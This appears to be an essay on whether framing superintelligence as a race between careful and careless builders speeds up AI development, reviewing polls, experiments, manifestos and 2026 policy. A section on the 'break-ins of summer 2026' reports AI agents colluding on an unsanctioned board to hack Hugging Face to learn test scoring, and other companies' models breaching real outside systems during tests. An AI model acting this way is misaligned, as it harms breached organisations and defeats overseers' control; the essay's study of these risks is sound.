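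This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about funders and legislators, the people critics mostly have in mind, because a foundation has to divide its money between the two concerns, while a survey respondent can rate both highly. Hoes and Gilardi also report only what readers believed about the risks, not whether they wanted AI companies to speed up or stop.

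Campaigners have found that worries about AI's present harms and about future catastrophe can support each other. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to rate messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covers the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and then turns to future catastrophe. All four groups responded well to it. But focus groups show which messages people like to hear, not how those messages affect what they do.

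### Messages about a race with China

A survey experiment from 2019, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, comes closest to testing race talk on the public. All the American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- *Pro-nationalist:* a senior security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead.
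- *Risks of an arms race:* Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- *Common humanity:* the article gave the same warning about war, and Stephen Hawking called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI, even if it worsened the arms race, and with cooperating with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

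The official's call to stay ahead had no clear effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and was the only message that changed opinions much. Hawking's article did not, although it gave the same warning about war. The difference may be due to the messenger or to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if each had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent.

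A larger limitation is that all participants, including those who saw no article, read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how hearing about a race affects people. It shows only that one more patriotic argument adds little once they have heard about it.

Respondents also saw hardly any conflict between investing more and cooperating. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). GovAI concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the two.

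A much smaller test suggests that imagining a conflict does not necessarily make people fatalistic. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 members of a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half of them considered a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China before estimating how likely the two countries were to cooperate in four ways. This group gave higher estimates than the rest (p = 0.04), though 38 percent of the group also authorised a military strike in the scenario. The sample is far too small to support a firm conclusion, and people can expect cooperation without supporting it.

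### How the wording moves the polls

In polls, Americans say they want their country to lead in AI, but also that they would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Their answer depends largely on whether the question mentions a downside.

In two surveys, most Americans said U.S. leadership in AI was at least somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Among Republicans, 54 percent called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

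In two surveys, most respondents favored AI safety rules even when the question named a drawback. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a majority chose stricter rules even when warned that America might lose its lead to China. A year earlier, most voters in another survey by the same firm had supported keeping that lead and slowing China down. Someone can consistently hold both views by wanting America to stay ahead but not being willing to give up safety rules for it.

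The clearest demonstration of what wording can do comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards or the same ban | 66% to 21% |

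Support for a ban is 63 percent or 21 percent, depending on the alternative offered. A campaigner for a ban and a lobbyist who says the public doesn't want one can both quote the same poll accurately.

The ban in these questions was temporary, lasting until research proved the more powerful systems safe. When the same voters could simply agree or disagree, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. Only 21 percent preferred a similar policy when the alternative was standards. People's tendency to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in polls probably explains part of the gap. Voters may also have thought the standards would achieve the same thing as a ban, since the question said the standards would have to keep AI from evading human control.

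Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an October 2025 poll that explained superhuman AI to 2,000 adults and then asked for their views on it. In the poll, 64 percent wanted nobody to build it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute, which was behind the pause letter and campaigns for a pause, chose the questions and explanations, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But polls from other organisations agree on the direction. For example, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll said AI development was moving too fast.

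The Future of Life Institute (2025) also reports in its fuller analysis that most respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway. People who argue for building first treat that belief as a reason to hurry, but most of the public evidently holds it and still wants to slow down. Their position differs from a founder's because hardly any of them could build a superintelligence first.

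Any poll is limited evidence for or against the critics' thesis, because a few hundred founders, investors and officials decide how fast AI develops. A framing that makes 95 percent of people more cautious could still start a race if it persuades some of the other 5 percent to found companies.

### Playing out the race

Researchers have also had people play the roles of developers and governments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually eight to twelve people play in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the other teams are doing that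 turn. A facilitator then decides what happens, including how safe an advanced AI turns out to be. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some disasters everyone loses.

In the games, the companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and trust, and deception was common, yet the games that ended well almost always involved some coordination. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which fits Nielsen's expectation of many superintelligences better than the assumption that one system determines the outcome. When one side got ahead, the other often used military force to keep it from deploying its system, much as Katzke and Futerman feared.

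Many of the players knew the dangers well. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and four were run for AI companies. If people like these race anyway, understanding the danger is evidently not enough to stop them.

But the game puts the players in a race from the start, and a player in the role of a technology company may cut corners because the role seems to call for it. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results, and then summarised their own impressions. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

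No group played a version that presented AI differently, so the games can't isolate the effect of a framing. The designers came close to making such a version in 2023, when they added a "policy tree" based on research into ways of governing advanced AI. Comparing the games that included the tree with earlier ones might have shown whether players race less when they have other options, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the tree out of the analysis.

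### Choosing between safe and fast

A laboratory game is less realistic than the actual AI race but easier to control. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 online participants as rival companies. Every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the points. Han also worked on the 2019 model in which developers copy whoever is doing best.

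A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

A player's best strategy depends heavily on these maximums. In a game of average length (nine rounds), a player who always chooses unsafe development wins against one who never does, and can expect about 109 points if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 49 if it is 60 percent and 12 if it is 90 percent. If both players always choose safety, each gets 59.

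Contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data, people were not more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not explain their choices.

The strongest other pattern the researchers found was that players responded to each other. When a player had just chosen safety and was level with the rival, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. OpenAI's 2025 clause on careless competitors follows roughly the same pattern.

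The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people act less safely. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step of a player's lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. But that result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns by exploring the data and that the patterns don't prove causation.

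Everyone in this experiment read the same description of the race, so it tested the effect of incentives, not framing. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The critics worry about a player who fears a shared catastrophe and thinks the rival is reckless, and who would therefore face a different problem.

### Rival visions of AI on paper

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for the effects of framing in texts by comparing three manifestos, each representing a camp in the debate. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded under another name, warns of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* calls for faster technological growth. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is about the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised communities.

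They put four sets of questions to each text:

- *Vision of the future:* What will society look like, and is AI a solution, a threat or a means of progress?
- *Social order and values:* Who wins, who loses, and which values matter most?
- *Science and technology:* Does AI continue earlier progress or break with it?
- *Determinism or agency:* Is AI's development inevitable, or can people direct it?

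MIRI argues that all of humanity would lose from a misaligned superintelligence, and it calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development. Andreessen regards entrepreneurs as the people who move society forward and regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such visions narrow the policies people consider by presenting AI's path as predetermined. In their account, those who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile.

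The manifestos don't fit that conclusion very well. MIRI would be unlikely to ask governments to halt something it considered unstoppable, and Oldenburg and Papyshev write that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable. Three manifestos can show which policies their authors prefer, but not whether any government considered fewer options after reading them.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used a much larger sample. They searched two academic databases for work on existential risk from AI, found 233 entries, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded on a coding sheet how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material, economic and political conditions it discussed.

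Many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues studied treated AI as a rival to humans or expected it to become conscious. Few considered who owns the infrastructure, how much power large technology companies have, or what effect politics might have. This supports the complaint that the safe-or-unsafe question leaves out who builds the technology and who decides. But Bareis and colleagues studied only peer-reviewed papers, and they note that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries.

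Bareis and colleagues also believe that stories of extinction are already changing policy. Their examples include SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, and a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 warning about extinction. In both cases, people who feared catastrophe asked for more caution, so these examples don't support the idea that such fear speeds up the race.

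The two studies even disagree about who belongs to which camp. Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policy, while Oldenburg and Papyshev chose him to represent its opponents. Andreessen's manifesto fits Oldenburg and Papyshev's description much better. Such disagreements make it hard to count framings in texts and then link the counts to policy.

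### The experiment nobody has run

None of this research tests the critics' thesis directly:

| Study | What varied | What researchers measured | Framing it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Competition or ethics; story, expert information or neither | Clicks and webinar attendance | Race talk, against ethics |
| GovAI | Three messages about an arms race | Support for military AI and for cooperation | Race talk |
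| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits | Beliefs about risks | Part of the safe-or-unsafe framing |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Nothing by design | Facilitators' impressions of play | None |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Risk of a private setback | Safe or unsafe choices | None |

Hoes and Gilardi test only part of the safe-or-unsafe framing. They varied whether people read about catastrophe, but not whether people read that a careful builder could prevent it, which is the idea that the argument for building first depends on. In the only study that observed people at AI companies, Gruetzemacher and colleagues watched them play a game.

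A better experiment would recruit AI engineers, managers and investors and randomly give each of them one of three short briefings with the same facts about the technology, the danger and the rivals. The first would present the outcome as depending on how careful the builder is, the second would present the question as whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, and the third would describe the technology without either framing. Participants would then play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game for real money, modified so that a disaster wipes out both players' earnings and players can stop or propose a binding limit on speed.

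The main result should be each player's opening move, because later moves also respond to what the other player does. Before moving, players would estimate how likely their rival was to go ahead regardless, and how careful they and their rival were. If the critics are right, players given the briefing about careful builders will move faster and reject more limits, especially if they consider themselves more careful than their rivals. If the briefing instead makes players slow down or accept limits more readily, that would seriously weaken the critics' thesis.

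The experiment would need nearly 400 people per briefing, or about 1,200 in all, to detect an increase from 50 to 60 percent in the share of players who open with the fast option. Recruiting that many professionals would be hard, but one survey has already reached more than 2,700 AI researchers. The analysis should look at the most extreme players as well as the average. Because choices in a game for small sums are a poor guide to what people do in their careers, the researchers should also ask participants a year later which projects they have joined, funded or left.

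## Framing superintelligence as something not to build

Some people who fear a deadly superintelligence want nobody, not even a careful builder, to build one, at least for now. They agree with the safe-or-unsafe framing about the danger, but reject the choice between good and bad builders.

### Why being first loses its value

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, however good the builder's intentions. In their view, developers grow AI systems rather than design them, adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well in training. Nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the system has picked up, and the aims may be odd by-products of the training. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, yet humans invented sweeteners without calories.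 Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one real attempt. Developers can practise on weak systems, but if they make a mistake with one that can overpower humanity, nobody will be left to correct it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, whether people survive does not depend on how careful the builder is, so the second premise of the argument for building first is false. A developer could still believe that someone will build superintelligence and that nobody in the field is more careful than they are, but those beliefs would not give them a reason to build it first.

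Under the earlier decision rule, joining the race cannot reduce the risk if superintelligence is certain to cause a catastrophe whoever builds it. If a rival is 80 percent likely to build one, a developer who joins raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 100 percent. Suppose instead that the developer estimates the risk at 95 percent if they build it and 100 percent if the rival does, with an even chance of winning and no extra risk from hurrying. Joining then lowers the risk only if the rival is more than 97.5 percent likely to build one when the developer stays out.

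In Tan's model, a warning that both players' systems will almost certainly fail can slow the race, but a warning about the scale of the disaster would not. A player gains from going first only if the prize exceeds the cost of deployment divided by the chance that the AI is aligned. With a cost of 1, the prize must be worth more than 1.4 if that chance is 70 percent, as in the earlier example, more than 10 if it is 10 percent, and more than 100 if it is 1 percent. If alignment is impossible, no prize is large enough.

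Developers would have to be nearly certain of disaster to give up the race, because the prize may be worth thousands of times the cost of deployment, and few people are that sure. A developer who puts the risk of disaster at 20 percent if they build superintelligence and 40 percent if their rival does has the same reasons to race as before. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tests each link of the argument, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, against events from 2023 to 2025, and is sceptical. But Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about systems that nobody had yet built, and both they and their critics would have expected people to survive the weaker systems of those years.

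They want a treaty that puts advanced chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They also want to ban research into more efficient AI methods and to have countries use force as a last resort to uphold the treaty. In their view, a single violator could kill everyone, so a treaty that only most countries obey would not be enough.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

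The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. By 5 February 2026 the statement had more than 130,000 signatures, according to a Fudan University report, compared with just over 30,000 for the pause letter.

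The heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence warning of 2023, which proposed no remedy. No head of a leading American AI company signed the new statement, though Tegmark, who leads the institute, says he personally invited each of them.

A ban "until it is safe" partly brings back the old question of whether a superintelligence would be safe. But the builder no longer decides the answer, and nobody builds while the experts disagree. This matters a great deal if developers tend to overrate themselves. In the earlier example, ten groups each have an independent 20 percent chance of overrating their own care, which gives an 89 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. If more than half of them had to make the same mistake before anyone could build, the chance would be below 1 percent. The real protection would be smaller, because scientists' errors are not independent: they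 read the same papers, and many work for the companies.

Companies would also have reason to prepare for the end of the ban. They could stockpile chips, hire staff, and fund the research that a consensus would depend on. Each could still tell itself that it should be first when building resumed.

Another problem is that the word "controllably" also covers a superintelligence that obeys a dictator. Requiring public support might block such a system, but the signatories don't say which country's public has to agree.

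Tegmark says the institute deliberately left its terms vague, expecting experts to draft the definitions once there was political will for a ban. Someone at OpenAI who declined to sign objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and feared that a prohibition would push companies or countries to develop AI in secret.

### Two camps or two plans

Tegmark wanted the statement to expose a division between people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race at all. He thinks those who would race tend to favour voluntary commitments, while their opponents favour binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts have judged them safe.

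*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on LessWrong, calls this division counterproductive. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build an aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race can't be stopped. A person can work on one and hope the other succeeds. Someone who thinks Plan 1 is unlikely to succeed can still say publicly that it would be good if it worked, and the post criticizes many people for being reluctant to do even that.

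The post blames a third group, people who want status and have convinced themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 often share workplaces and friends with them, and pick up their reluctance. The post gives no evidence of this group's size, and motives are hard to check from outside. But the argument for building first requires the same belief that the post describes, that one will be more careful than others.

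One commenter pointed to a direct conflict between the plans. A person who isn't trying to stop the race, and who thinks their own side takes alignment more seriously, will want their side to go faster. This applies to people at a leading company, whose plan requires the company to stay at the front, but much less to someone who studies alignment at a university and publishes the results.

Another commenter, who had spoken to sincere supporters of Plan 2, reported that they doubted that AI would make a sudden leap in ability, or that it was so hard to build an AI that accepts correction. They also thought that an AI with only a slight concern for humans might leave humanity the solar system. Anyone who shares these views will not accept that being first has no value, though none of them implies that racing is wise.

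### Building tools instead

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also works at the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Instead of superintelligence, he proposes building systems with only one or two of these properties, which can be very useful and still manageable. A system that combines all three at or above the best human level could replace people, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control one far above that level.

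He therefore wants governments to "close the gates" to the combination and let companies develop what he calls Tool AI. He proposes four measures:

- Developers measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments cap both amounts, with the help of security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems with all three properties face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even if they took every precaution. Developers of more limited systems get protection from it.
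- The most dangerous systems need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone develops them, and weaker systems face lighter rules.

This addresses the race more directly than a prohibition alone does. Aguirre thinks everyone in the race believes that intelligence is power and that they would be its best steward. He replies that AGI will take power rather than grant it, so the winner would not get what they were racing for. Companies could still make money from medicine, science and education.

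But his boundary is difficult to maintain. A general model becomes more autonomous when someone connects it to software that lets it act, and customers want that because an assistant that finishes a job is more useful than one that waits for instructions. Aguirre noted in 2025 that the major companies were already putting vast resources into autonomy. The caps on computing power would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing power.

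Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people have the science and institutions to build them safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision. So he postpones the question of safety, as the signatories of the 2025 statement do.

### A delay until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, goes into more detail about how a delay might work. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Developers publish all their AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six writers, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* that this meant "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The two countries also enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could wreck the other's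 AI hardware. This resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025.

Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues accept that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, but they object to leaving it to the winner of a race. They expect humans to lose control if the race continues. Even if a company did align its AI, they think a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Their best guess is that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on, perhaps because they consider themselves "the lesser evil" compared with Xi Jinping or rival chief executives. They present this as speculation about motives, but it is close to what Altman wrote about Google in 2015.

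The plan calls for publishing the research so that outsiders can check what companies are doing and no company gets far enough ahead to dominate. Publication would also give a secret project access to the best methods in the world, so the plan depends on governments finding hidden data centres.

The project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation and does not expect governments to follow it. *AI 2040* takes the form of a story because its writers think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which they succeed. Even in the story, the agreement comes only just in time.

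### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, about nine months after the book and the statement came out, AI agents attacked Hugging Face and gave governments a more concrete concern. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

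Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence to the contrary. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report incidents at Meta and Google.

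These incidents weaken the belief that one company is much more careful than the rest, because the companies best known for warning about AI failed in much the same way as a company that had dismissed such warnings. The incidents are not evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

The break-ins also make it hard to credit framing with the political changes that followed. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, before the Hugging Face attack, but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. By late September they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The break-ins are the most obvious reason for the channel.

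But other things changed besides the incidents. In early September, three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI might escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation before the announcement. Campaigners used the incidents to support a ban they already wanted. The day before Xi's visit to the White House, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to do so "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A break-in by itself could just as well lead to better security tests, and people will see it as a reason to ban superintelligence only if they already have some belief about where AI is heading.

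### What Washington did

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) applies in some form to any ban on superintelligence. A law that takes effect only once a system far outperforms humans comes too late, but one that takes effect earlier will probably cover products that people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is a clearer target, but companies already use AI in much of their research, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

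President Trump's position moved back and forth. Axios wrote in July that his administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

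He had moved from denying the danger to accepting some precautions, as long as they didn't make America lose its lead, but he was still far from deciding not to build superintelligence.

The think tank RAND gave American officials a way to avoid choosing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which is to spend money now on keeping every option open. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome. RAND sets out seven possible strategies, from American dominance to a verified global moratorium, and five uncertainties that should decide between them:

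| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed is stronger |
| Can humans and advanced AI coexist? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Only coercion can restrain anyone |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may be sensible | Nobody can dictate terms |
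| Can a country suppress rival programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead regardless |

The table separates beliefs that people in this debate often accept or reject together. A moratorium makes most sense if danger is close, coexistence is impossible and countries can agree to hold back. An official who accepts the first two beliefs but doubts the third ends up favouring threats against foreign data centres.

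RAND's stated purpose is to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives "with agency". These goals may conflict, because a moratorium would require America to give up some of its advantage. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly what RAND calls acceleration, which relies on markets to produce safety as a by-product. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

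### What Beijing and the United Nations did

Chinese official media have given some space to the idea of holding back. In February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the 2025 statement with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In July, Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool of people"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (Wen, 2026). The slogan in its title is consistent with Aguirre's position. Neither article commits the government to anything, but editors at such publications choose their themes carefully.

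The extinction warnings had a mixed reception in China. The Global Times reported on the Anthropic researchers' fears, in an article translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). But officials rebuffed "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article that says Beijing is more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the subject. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the party's hold on power.

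When Xi asks for AI to stay "under human control", as he did at the White House on 24 September, he may not mean what Yudkowsky means. A party that fears disorder wants AI that obeys the state, so it has good reason to dislike an uncontrollable superintelligence and also to want a controllable one.

A day or so later, the two governments announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to open the channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't show that the two sides agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had accepted the term, but the Chinese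 text doesn't use it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

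The agreement limits how armies use AI but not what AI either country can build. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions that same week.

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could ban superintelligence or only set rules for building it.

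### Cheating, delay and despair

Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, which gives inspectors one advantage. Their job would be harder if better methods let a smaller data centre do the same work. RAND wants America to fund technology to verify agreements, whichever strategy it chooses, which suggests that existing tools are not good enough.

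Even a small yearly chance of successful cheating adds up over a long ban. Suppose two countries each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of successfully hiding a superintelligence project from 2029 through 2039. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent, and with five countries it is 67 percent. A delay can be worthwhile even if inspectors aren't perfect, but these figures show why Yudkowsky and Soares want such low limits on chips.

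A government has no reason to cheat on a treaty banning superintelligence if it accepts that any superintelligence would kill its own citizens too. But it may well try if it puts that danger at 15 percent and expects the winner of the race to dominate the world. The treaty therefore has to restrain the signatories that find the warnings least convincing.

A ban also forgoes whatever good a superintelligence would have done in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. On the extravagant assumption that a superintelligence built in 2029 would end all death at once, waiting until 2040 would lead to about 660 million more deaths, equal to 8 percent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. The reduction needed would be much smaller if Tool AI could deliver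 many of the same cures, or if future generations count.

Some readers of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* worry that a long ban would give wars and political crises more time to disrupt it, and that the bureaucracy enforcing it may stifle harmless innovation. Others think governments won't agree to anything until they have seen a frightening demonstration. They may prefer to race towards such a demonstration and then use their lead to work on safety, which is the same plan as Aschenbrenner's but aimed at a different audience.

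Absolute warnings can also make people give up. Someone who believes that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and that someone surely will, has no reason to campaign. RAND's list includes a strategy for that situation, which is for America to build remote, self-sustaining settlements so that some humans survive if everything else fails. A fatalist at an AI company may stay, thinking that leaving would change nothing. Most of the public doesn't seem to react this way, since in polls people who expect superhuman AI to arrive still want to slow it down.

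### Warnings that advertise the prize

A government can take the danger of superintelligence seriously only if it believes superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but that belief also makes superintelligence look worth having.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts a decisive military advantage and then asks whether the free world can avoid destroying itself on the way. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes an "unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it" and recommends protecting American laboratories from Chinese spies. The advantage it describes depends on control, so a superintelligence that nobody can control would not give it to anyone.

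*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the reasoning that worries critics, which is that if the stakes rise with the power of AI, people who expect superintelligence should care most about a democracy winning. The post then argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. *Beating China to ASI* (2025) notes that people who expect AI to kill everyone, whichever country builds it, already see no benefit in beating China.

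Yudkowsky and Soares can say that their warning, taken as a whole, implies that no one would gain by building superintelligence, but they can't make officials accept all of it. An official can be persuaded in a few minutes that a machine smarter than every general would be useful in a war, but may need years of technical argument to be persuaded that alignment will fail. Officials who are convinced of the military value and only worried about alignment have more reason to race than before hearing the warning.

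### More restraint or more racing

Recently, fear of a deadly superintelligence has produced more attempts at restraint than new reasons to race. In 2026 it contributed to a bill in Congress, two rounds of agreement between the American and Chinese presidents, and companies' proposals for limits. There is much less evidence that a new fear of extinction led anyone to speed up that year. Fear of losing to China and hope of profit were already strong motives for racing, and America's restrictions on chips date from 2022.

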